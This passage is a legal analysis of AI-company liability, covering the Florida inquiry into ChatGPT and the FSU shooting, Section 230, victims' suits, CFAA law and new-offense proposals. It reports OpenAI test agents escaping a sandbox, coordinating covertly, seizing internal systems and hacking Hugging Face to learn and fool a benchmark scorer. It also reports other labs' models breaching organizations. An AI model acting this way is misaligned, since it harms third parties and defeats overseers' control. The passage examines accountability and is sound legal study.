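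The First Amendment therefore adds little to OpenAI's defense against aiding. To prove that charge, prosecutors would have to show that someone meant to help Ikner kill, and the Constitution would probably not protect help given with that intent. The First Amendment matters more for manslaughter, which could punish giving information carelessly as well as assisting deliberately. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend by phone and text to go through with his suicide. But Carter knew whom she was talking to and what he was doing as she spoke. A rule that made developers criminally liable for accurate answers to strangers could lead them to withhold a lot of useful information.

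A chatbot's output may also not be protected speech at all. No person chooses the words of a particular answer, but employees influence them through training and policies, and users have their own interest in receiving information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a Florida teenager's suicide, a federal judge refused at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a similar argument from Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. Prosecutors could strengthen this argument by basing their case on how OpenAI designed and released ChatGPT rather than on the content of individual answers.

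### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law of 1996, prohibits treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. This is why social networks usually aren't liable for their users' posts. The law makes an exception for federal criminal statutes but not for state ones, and it forbids liability under any state law that is inconsistent with it. Florida's prosecutors, unlike federal prosecutors, therefore have to deal with Section 230.

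In 2016, a California judge dismissed state pimping charges against Backpage's executives because Section 230 protected them as publishers of other people's advertisements. That immunity did not stop federal prosecutors from bringing their own case in 2018.

The protection probably does not cover a chatbot's own words. It covers only information from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. ChatGPT generated the answers to Ikner's questions, so on the most natural reading OpenAI is at least partly responsible for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this in 2023 during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion case to *Taamneh*, but the Court did not decide the question.

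The argument for the opposite view is that a language model learns from text other people wrote and answers according to what the user asks. Courts have protected search engines that rearrange or summarize other people's material, and a chatbot that accurately repeats a public fact looks somewhat similar. This argument is stronger for a short quotation from a web page than for advice the model composed over a long conversation. A court might protect some answers but not others.

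Jimmy Patronis, a Republican congressman from Florida, cited the shooting in calling for the repeal of Section 230, WPTV reports. Repeal would change little in this case if Section 230 does not cover ChatGPT's answers. If a court did apply it, repeal would remove one defense, but the state would still have to prove intent or culpable negligence.

### The victims' suits

Civil courts could rule on duty and causation before any criminal court considers them. Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court in northern Florida in May 2026. She alleges in her complaint that the conversations fed Ikner's delusions and "emboldened and encouraged him to carry out the plan". According to LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), she also alleges that ChatGPT, and by extension OpenAI, should have realized that his messages, taken together, would lead to mass casualties.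 In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Joshi went further and said that "OpenAI knew this would happen."

Reese Gourley, a survivor of the shooting, also sued OpenAI in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026). Two women, Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins, filed complaints in the same federal court against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

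OpenAI has answered that it could not have known what Ikner was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argued, in a motion against three of the suits, that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a "product" under product liability law. After the plaintiffs amended their complaints, OpenAI asked the court on November 25 to dismiss amended suits, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026).

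Florida law supports arguments on both sides. People generally have no duty to prevent crimes by others. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court held that even a psychiatrist had no duty to warn a man whom his patient later killed. But the state's supreme court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk must take reasonable care to reduce it. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI created such a risk by running a chatbot that assisted Ikner. Under that argument, they would not need to show that OpenAI had a special duty to control him.

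Florida's legislature later changed the rule for psychiatrists, requiring them to tell the police about certain specific threats by patients. A similar statute for chatbots could define which threats count and whom a company must call. Without one, a judge has to work out the duty from general principles, and OpenAI learns what it was required to do only after the shooting.

The evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk beforehand is stronger in the suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people before taking her own life. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violating its rules on violent content, but it decided that her messages did not meet its test of an "imminent and credible" risk and did not tell the police. She later opened a second account. British Columbia, a school district and private plaintiffs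 sued OpenAI and Altman in California, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). In the Florida case, OpenAI says it identified Ikner's account only after the attack. A court could therefore find that OpenAI owed a duty to the victims in British Columbia without finding that it owed one to those in Tallahassee.

The public may also learn more about OpenAI's conduct from the Tumbler Ridge suits than from a criminal investigation. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the company's request to keep the conversations secret. She allowed redactions only for a name and for instructions on making explosives or other weapons, and ordered the plaintiffs' fuller complaints into the public record by December 8.

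A ruling for the Florida plaintiffs would give prosecutors limited help. The families must prove duty, carelessness and causation only to the civil standard, and a federal trial judge's interpretation of Florida law would not bind a state criminal court. A jury verdict that OpenAI was negligent would also not establish culpable negligence. But a ruling that OpenAI had no duty to act would badly weaken any manslaughter charge based on its failure to report Ikner. If the families could not prove to the civil standard that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, prosecutors would have little reason to expect to prove it to the stricter criminal standard.

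### What Florida could achieve without a conviction

OpenAI has already had to deal with the investigation's demands for its rules on violent users. The dates of its policy changes could show whether it tightened those rules before or after the shooting, and the organizational charts could help investigators find the managers responsible. Florida's public-records law generally keeps records of active criminal investigations confidential but opens many of them once a case is closed, with exceptions such as trade secrets. Legislators and other companies might therefore still learn how OpenAI handled threats if Uthmeier decides not to bring charges.

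Prosecutors could also negotiate an agreement not to charge OpenAI. In return, the company might report certain threats to the police, have outsiders test how ChatGPT responds to signs of planned violence, and accept a monitor. OpenAI has reasons to consider such terms even if it expects to win, because a public homicide trial would be expensive and embarrassing. But the terms would reflect the parties' bargaining positions, and nobody outside the case would have a right to help write them.

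The agreement would also bind only OpenAI, so Florida could not use it to make Anthropic, Google or a small chatbot company test its models or report dangerous users. Other developers might copy the terms to reduce their legal risk, but they could choose which ones to copy and abandon them later. Some might react to the investigation by sending the police large numbers of harmless conversations. Others might review fewer conversations, so that no employee would know enough to become a defendant. A legislature could discourage both reactions by setting one reporting threshold for every company and requiring each to look for conversations that meet it.

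## Intrusions by AI agents and the federal hacking law, from July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had told them to attack another company. In Florida, prosecutors can convict the gunman whatever they decide about OpenAI. The Hugging Face break-in had no human intruder, so prosecutors would not have to account for another person's free choice, but they would have trouble finding anyone who intended the crime. Congress wrote the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, for people who enter computers on purpose.

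### The break-in and who disclosed it

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In this benchmark, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and the company had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI wrote in its August 26 technical report that the agents began reaching the public internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. An internal research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of this activity.

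About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Many of the agents had received tasks that turned out to be impossible. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

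Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and July 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be related to hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models on its site.

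Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. On July 20 it connected that activity with the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 it made a public statement.

That statement led Anthropic to search its own test records. It found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no access. Meta has also reported breaches by its agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) includes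 Google among the companies whose models have carried out such hacks.

Prosecutors can learn little from the independent inquiry about what OpenAI's employees knew. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company. They studied the agents' behavior and excluded the company's handling of the incident. They also used AI agents for much of the analysis, and described those agents as often unreliable. Most of the public evidence about employees therefore comes from OpenAI.

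### What the statute punishes

Four offenses in the CFAA, section 1030 of title 18, might apply:

- Obtaining information: intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and getting information from it. Prosecutors do not have to prove damage.
- Intentional damage: knowingly sending a program or command and, by doing so, intentionally damaging a computer without authorization.
- Reckless damage: intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage.
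- Resulting damage: intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and causing damage and loss, even if the intruder had no reason to expect either.

The penalties depend on the defendant's state of mind. Intentional damage can bring an individual up to ten years in prison for a first offense, while resulting damage is a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison. A company convicted of the misdemeanor faces a fine of up to $200,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more.

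Three of these offenses require intentional access. The intentional-damage offense does not mention access, but the defendant must have intended the damage. Congress has therefore not made it a crime to be reckless about whether one's software breaks into a stranger's computer, because recklessness counts only after someone has broken in on purpose.

The Justice Department's charging policy reinforces this. As quoted by Johnson, it requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time why the access was unauthorized. The policy is internal guidance, so the department can change it and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. It also directs prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers, but that exception would fit OpenAI poorly, because the company was testing its own models and had no plan to look for flaws at Hugging Face.

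| Element | Which offenses require it | The Hugging Face incident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer used in interstate commerce | All four | Hugging Face serves users across the country | Met |
| Access by a person or company | All except intentional damage | OpenAI ran the agents, and no customer directed them | Contested |
| No authorization | All four, in slightly different forms | Hugging Face gave no permission | Met |
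| Intent to enter without authorization | All except intentional damage | No employee is known to have chosen the target or known of the entry | Fails on the public evidence |
| Information obtained | Obtaining information | Credentials and four private code repositories | Met |
| Damage, meaning impaired data or systems | The three damage offenses | Agents changed a private code repository and ran code on production systems, but public models were intact | Contested |
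| Intent to cause damage | Intentional damage | No sign of it in any employee | Fails |
| Recklessness about damage | Reckless damage | OpenAI resumed testing after several warnings | Contested |
| Loss | Resulting damage | Hugging Face had to investigate and replace credentials | Probably met |

### Whose access it was

Within weeks of the break-in, a federal appeals court considered what "access" means for AI agents. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user, and Amazon had sued to keep the agent out. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the CFAA. It held that the user, not Perplexity, was responsible for accessing Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

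The ruling helps OpenAI less than it may seem to. The judges called the agent "a tool, not a person", according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, so someone else must have accessed the system. In Amazon's case, the shopper was the obvious candidate. At Hugging Face, no customer was involved, and OpenAI chose the model, the task and the safeguards. The court also expressly left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself would be the one gaining entry. A judge applying the same reasoning to the July incident could decide that OpenAI gained the access, but prosecutors would still have to show that it intended to.

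The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI, and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, which he described as another experiment that escaped the lab (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program in 1988 that crashed thousands of computers. He said he had meant no damage, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court held that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access. The government could prove this easily because he had written the worm to get into computers he had no right to use. He misjudged how fast it would spread. OpenAI's mistake was about whether its agents could get out at all, so it bears on whether the company intended unauthorized access, the element on which Morris had no defense.

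### Recklessness

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, propose a way around this difficulty in *AI Gone Rogue*. They argue that a company might be guilty of reckless damage if it told a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately turned off its safeguards and left it some connection to the outside world. This describes recklessness well, but the statute applies recklessness to the damage and separately requires intentional access. The theory therefore works only if a court treats the decision to run the test as intentional access to Hugging Face's systems.

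Their closest precedent for that step is *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which owners claimed that a remote software update had disabled their cars' radios. A federal judge in Georgia let the suit continue although Porsche had not meant to break anything. The case differs in that Porsche deliberately sent the update to those cars, while nobody at OpenAI is known to have sent anything to Hugging Face.

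If a court accepted the theory, the evidence of recklessness would be substantial. According to OpenAI, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access by May 26. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal software store with administrator powers. The tests resumed on July 7, a day before agents found another way out. The company also concedes that the monitoring it uses in its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's report as an admission that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

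OpenAI would answer that it took the July 5 discovery seriously. It shut down the affected system, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. A company that tries to fix a problem but does it badly may be negligent rather than reckless. Jurors could reasonably disagree about a two-day pause.

The blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points to an even earlier warning. A May 2026 paper on ExploitGym, with a co-author from OpenAI, reported that one model captured 210 pieces of target data but earned credit for only 120, because it reached the other 90 through flaws other than the assigned one. This shows that agents would take shortcuts inside a test, but it is weaker evidence that they would leave the test and attack a company.

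### Bailey, Ohm and Kajunju

Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. His view deserves weight because he worked on the policy that steered prosecutors away from good-faith researchers and knows how the department screens these cases.

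Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argued the opposite before a Senate subcommittee on September 30. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment "containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The comparison holds for the conduct, since an employee who took Hugging Face's passwords and downloaded its private code would have no serious defense. METR also found agents that wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. If a human had written that, prosecutors would have proof of intent.

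But replacing the agent with a human adds what the real case lacks, an employee with wrongful intent. An analysis on Mondaq, a website for law-firm articles, notes that a company's guilt depends on such an employee. Even then, convicting OpenAI would not be automatic, because respondeat superior requires that the employee meant at least partly to benefit the company. Someone who hacked a third party to cheat on OpenAI's own test would have given OpenAI a false result and a scandal. Prosecutors could reply that the employee was trying to complete assigned work, which courts often accept as enough.

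Ohm testified that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for statutes based on human intent. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a law limited to those harms would not have covered it unless Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure.

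Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that the first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know they were capable of it, but that nobody can say that after a second, third or fourth incident. He regards any repetition as "at a minimum knowing".

Kajunju's argument is persuasive about foreseeability, which would greatly help a plaintiff in a negligence suit and would help a prosecutor prove recklessness. It does not establish intent to access. A trucking company that has had three crashes knows that a fourth is likely, but it does not intend the fourth or know when it is happening. Congress deliberately drew this distinction in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the access offenses. The Senate committee explained that the result had to be the person's "conscious objective". Kajunju's argument would have more force under the older wording.

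The evidence since July shows how a case for intent could develop. CNA reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behavior. California, which sued the company in November, alleges that on September 20 another agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If a manager had watched an agent enter a stranger's server during those two hours, known it had no permission and let it continue in order to see what it would do, that would meet the charging policy's test of awareness. A court could fairly treat the continued operation as intentional access by the company. California does not allege that anyone did this, and querying a chatbot may not count as unauthorized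 access.

### Willful blindness

Prosecutors might instead argue that OpenAI deliberately avoided the truth, which courts can treat as knowledge. The Supreme Court took this doctrine from criminal law and set out a test for it in a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A company had copied a French firm's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. It rejected the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", as too easy for the plaintiff to meet.

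The fact in question would be that OpenAI's agents were entering computers without permission. After the warnings of May and June, some employees might have believed that agents would reach the internet again, but that is different from believing that they were probably breaking into another company. The second part of the test also seems unmet, because OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts. They reached the wrong conclusion on June 27, but people who investigate and underestimate what they find have not avoided the truth. Their conduct looks much more like the indifference to a known risk that the Court held insufficient.

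Blumenthal (2026), the Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on September 9 about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing and made its newest model harder to audit. If an internal message showed that OpenAI had done so to avoid learning about further intrusions, prosecutors would have the deliberate step they need. But in the text published by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal says the company appeared to be putting performance and profit first. Making a model less transparent in order to improve it would be a bad decision, but it would not be willful blindness.

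Even a strong showing might not be enough, because the doctrine substitutes for knowledge and the access offenses require intent. Prosecutors would have to argue that a company intends the entry if it knows its agent is entering a computer and keeps the agent running. That argument is reasonable for an intrusion in progress, but much less reasonable for one that the company only suspects will happen someday.

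### Adding up what employees knew

OpenAI's report could support another argument, because different people knew different parts of what had happened. One team saw the message board in May, the on-call staff linked an alert to ExploitGym in June, and responders found the takeover in July. The company says the significance of the message board was not apparent at the time to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. In his letter, Blumenthal also cited an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

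In *Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not file the reports that federal law required. The appeals court held that jurors could add up employees' knowledge, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing information among its staff.

If its employees' knowledge were pooled, OpenAI would count as having known by July 7 that its agents could communicate secretly, reach the internet and seize internal systems. That could be important evidence if the legal question were whether OpenAI had been reckless. But pooling cannot produce a fact that no employee had, and as far as anyone has shown, no one at OpenAI knew before July 20 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had probed Hugging Face as early as May 13, using two compromised user accounts, according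 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI did not detect the probing at the time, so it adds nothing to what employees knew.

The bank also had a duty to report. Its employees' combined knowledge mattered because it showed that the bank had the information it needed to comply. The judge in the San Bruno pipeline case against PG&E similarly allowed prosecutors to rely on employees' combined knowledge because federal rules gave the utility a duty to prevent violations. The CFAA does not require OpenAI to contain its agents or to combine warnings from different teams. Congress could impose such a duty, or it could attribute an agent's acts to the company that runs it, as some proposed amendments would.

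### Why a victim may not press the case

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. By July 21 its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". These statements may well be right, and they would also help OpenAI's lawyers at a trial.

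Hugging Face had practical reasons to cooperate. OpenAI held the records that explained how the attack had begun, and the two companies investigated it together. Hugging Face had tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a program that offers OpenAI's models without those restrictions. A trial would also have drawn attention to flaws in Hugging Face's software. Hugging Face also depends on AI developers as users. In September Nvidia was buying the company for nearly $13 billion, and OpenAI is an important customer for Nvidia's chips.

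Federal prosecutors don't need a victim's consent, and they can subpoena a reluctant company. But under the charging policy they should consider how a prosecution would affect the victim, and jurors may wonder why they should convict a defendant the victim has forgiven. Hugging Face could also sue for its losses under the CFAA's civil provision, but it would have the same problem proving intentional access.

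Outsiders can fill only part of the gap. Liu reports that on September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The suit seeks an order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called it "completely without merit". The agents hacked a company, not the nonprofit, so a court may question whether the nonprofit has the right to sue.

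Some victims never learn of an intrusion. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered found out because Anthropic reviewed its records and told them. If prosecutors charged companies based on such disclosures, companies might make fewer of them, unless the law required the reports, as some states now do for certain incidents. METR similarly worried that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and said this had influenced some of its editing decisions. Cohen and colleagues hope for the opposite effect. They advise companies to document each decision to weaken a safeguard, because a written risk analysis can be a good defense against a charge of recklessness. But the same document would be damaging evidence if it showed that the company had predicted the escape and gone ahead anyway.

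### The status of a federal criminal case

No federal criminal investigation of OpenAI over the break-in appears to have been public by December 2026. The confirmed inquiries were the FTC's, Hawley's in the Senate, and state consumer-protection matters. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* describes one of the state matters, which Alabama's attorney general opened in July. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no criminal investigation existed, since the Justice Department normally refuses to confirm or deny investigations, and Hugging Face's report to law enforcement could have started one.

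Trump's June order told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It did not change what prosecutors have to prove, and it mainly describes criminal users rather than developers that lose control of a test. Techdirt cites TechCrunch's suggestion that the Justice Department might be keener to bring charges if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. The elements would be just as hard to prove against a Chinese company, but prosecutors would still decide whether to investigate. They generally have five years to bring a CFAA charge, so they have until July 2031 to find an employee who knew what the agents were doing.

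## Proposals for new crimes aimed at AI companies

When an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers and no employee meant it to, no federal crime clearly covers the company that ran it. Courts or lawmakers could close this gap by treating the agent's acts as the company's own. Lawmakers could also make it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm, or write narrower offenses for particular products such as chatbots. The Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors could not charge OpenAI with a new crime over the July 2026 break-in.

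### Treating the system's acts as the company's

In a series of articles, Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has developed the first approach. Under respondeat superior, a company acts through its employees. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) argues that this rule makes sense because companies control their employees and benefit from their work, and that both reasons extend to software. Diamantis would treat what an AI system does as the act of any company that has substantial control over the system and claims substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include designing, monitoring, and updating the system, and being able to override it or shut it down.

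Uber had all these powers over the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, so under this rule Uber was driving. Prosecutors would still have had to prove that Uber drove recklessly. The rule is harder to apply to the 2015 death of Wanda Holbrook, a worker at a Michigan car-parts factory. A robot entered an area where it was not supposed to be and killed her. Her employer benefited from the robot but apparently had not designed it, and may have had no way to modify or stop it. If so, the act would belong to whichever company did have those powers.

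Diamantis would attribute a harm to a business only if it both had control and benefited. A business that uses Google's search engine benefits from it but does not control it, so it would not be responsible for what the engine does. A social network controls its platform, but it would not be responsible for a user's crime there if it made no money from the crime. OpenAI could use the social network example in Florida, since it gained nothing from the shooting. The Hugging Face break-in fits his rule better because OpenAI built the agents, ran them for its own research and could have shut them down. But OpenAI could still argue that it gained nothing from the break-in itself, and his article does not fully settle whether the benefit must come from the system in general or from the harmful use.

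Attributing an act to a company is not enough to convict it of most crimes, which also require a state of mind. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) proposes that courts sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" the information on its servers and "intends" the decisions its automated systems reach. Diamantis put the test more simply in a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), writing that the law should treat a company that uses algorithms in place of employees as having the same state of mind as a company whose employees behaved the same way. If a jury would infer from a bank's loan refusals that its loan officers meant to discriminate, it could infer the same about a bank whose software refused the same loans.

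This would write Paul Ohm's comparison of the agents to OpenAI employees into law. A jury could infer intent from what the agents did, and the CFAA's requirement of intentional access would no longer protect the company.

Diamantis's articles differ on how the rule would treat a careful company. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) would make the company liable just as if the algorithm were a human employee. The main complaint about respondeat superior would then apply, which is that it convicts companies even when a rogue employee evaded their reasonable precautions. Diamantis shares that complaint, and wrote in *Corporate Criminal Minds* that the doctrine produces results "wholly at odds" with the major theories of what criminal law is for. His 2021 article avoids the problem by leaving fault as a separate question, and it points to other scholars' ways of deciding fault. William Laufer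 would ask what state of mind an average company of similar size and structure would have had, and Pamela Bucy would ask whether the company's ethos encouraged the crime.

Diamantis thinks judges might adopt his rule themselves, because judges created respondeat superior. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Amazon and Perplexity left them some room to do so. But the Supreme Court has held that an unexpected judicial expansion of a criminal statute cannot apply to earlier conduct, so the first defendant would have a good argument for acquittal. A statute would give companies clearer warning.

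### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, would create a new offense instead. His essay, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), appeared on August 28, two days after OpenAI's report on the break-in. Prosecutors would have to prove two things, and the company could then defend itself:

- An AI system caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. Nobody needs to have known about the harm or intended it.
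- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Both internal use and public release count as deployment.
- The company escapes conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

Slabe took the structure from section 199 of the United Kingdom's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organization is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organization. The organization has a defense if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The offense took effect in September 2025. Parliament had already used the same design in 2010 for bribery and in 2017 for helping others evade tax.

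Section 199, the British model, applies only after a person has committed fraud, so prosecutors have to prove every element of that crime before anyone examines the company's procedures. Slabe replaces the underlying crime with harm, because an AI system cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would not have to fit a machine's behavior to a statute written for people, which he counts as a main advantage over Diamantis's approach.

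Requiring an underlying crime separates wrongful harm from lawful harm. A trading system that outperforms its rivals may lawfully cost them millions of dollars, and a chatbot's accurate answer may ruin a dishonest business. Without that requirement, Congress would have to list the harms it meant to cover, such as deaths, serious injuries and unauthorized entry into computers. It would also have to choose the threshold carefully, because one based on injuries or large financial losses could exclude the Hugging Face break-in that prompted the proposal.

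Slabe's proposal counts public release as deployment, so a developer that publishes a model's weights could be held responsible for copies it can no longer monitor or stop. Diamantis's control test would probably exempt that developer. Read literally, Slabe's proposal would not cover a business that builds a careless agent on another company's model, because the business has deployed a system but not developed it. Slabe would also let prosecutors rely on harm to which the system "materially contributed". This standard is looser than the causation rule in *Burrage* and could cover a chatbot that helped a gunman plan an attack.

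Slabe cites TD Bank to show that American law already punishes companies for poor precautions. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to maintain an anti-money-laundering program and makes willful violations a crime. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to charges that included conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate program. Over six years it had not automatically monitored about 92 percent of its transaction volume, some $18.3 trillion, and three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank and its parent agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and the regulators, and to accept a monitor.

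The case does show that Congress will criminalize compliance failures and that prosecutors can win a very large penalty for one. It gives less support to the rest of Slabe's design. The government, not the bank, carried the burden of proof, and it had to show willfulness. Regulators and internal auditors had repeatedly warned the bank about its monitoring. The law also specified what the bank's compliance program had to contain, including internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. No federal law requires frontier developers to have a comparable program.

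Slabe also objects that respondeat superior disregards a company's precautions and that a pattern of harmful conduct may be hard and expensive to prove. The first objection applies to the version in *Employed Algorithms*, but much less to the 2021 article, which separates fault from conduct. The second is stronger, since a criminal court would require better evidence than METR could gather in its short inquiry at OpenAI.

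### Florida's plan and the GUARD Act

James Uthmeier's plan in Florida is broader, or at least vaguer, than either design. He proposed the legislation on September 8, 2026, five months after he opened the criminal investigation of OpenAI. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) describes it as penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes", while WFSU describes the target as companies whose products aid or abet crimes. The Florida Legislature would have to approve the plan, and its next regular session begins in March 2027.

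A chatbot that defrauds a customer without being told to has done something like committing a crime, while one that answers a gunman's questions has at most helped with someone else's. Abetting requires intent under existing law, so a software program cannot abet anyone in the legal sense. Legislators would therefore have to say whose intent counts. If they required a company employee to intend the crime, prosecutors would face the same obstacle they face now. If they required no fault by anyone, a company could be guilty because one user in millions got around good safeguards.

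Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* makes a general argument against this kind of liability while criticizing a different bill. It argues that lawmakers who would not punish a gun manufacturer for a murder should not hold an AI developer responsible for a user's misuse. As in the Florida case, the comparison is weaker for a chatbot that composes its own advice, and it does not apply to an agent that acts without a malicious user.

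Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill on chatbots and minors, in October 2025. According to Reason, it has twelve co-sponsors from both parties. As introduced, the bill would create two criminal offenses, each with a fine of up to $100,000. A company would commit the first by designing or offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. The second also requires knowledge or recklessness, but covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence.

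Under these offenses, prosecutors would not have to prove that the chatbot caused a death, which is one of the hardest parts of the Florida case. They would still have to prove what a person knew or disregarded. The offense would apply if engineers saw test results in which a chatbot encouraged suicide and the company released it unchanged, but it would be hard to apply if nobody had run the test. The bill would not cover an agent that breaks into a server. Its fine is also small for a large developer, although the total would depend on whether a court counted one offense per chatbot or per conversation.

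Most of the GUARD Act is regulation. It would ban AI companions for minors and make companies freeze existing accounts until users verified their age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns that this could link every conversation to a verified identity. Reason adds that one verification company left users' identity records exposed for more than a year. Both objections are to the age checks, and Congress could pass the bill's criminal offenses without requiring those checks. In 2026, Reason judged the act the most likely of Hawley's AI bills to become law. Bills lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

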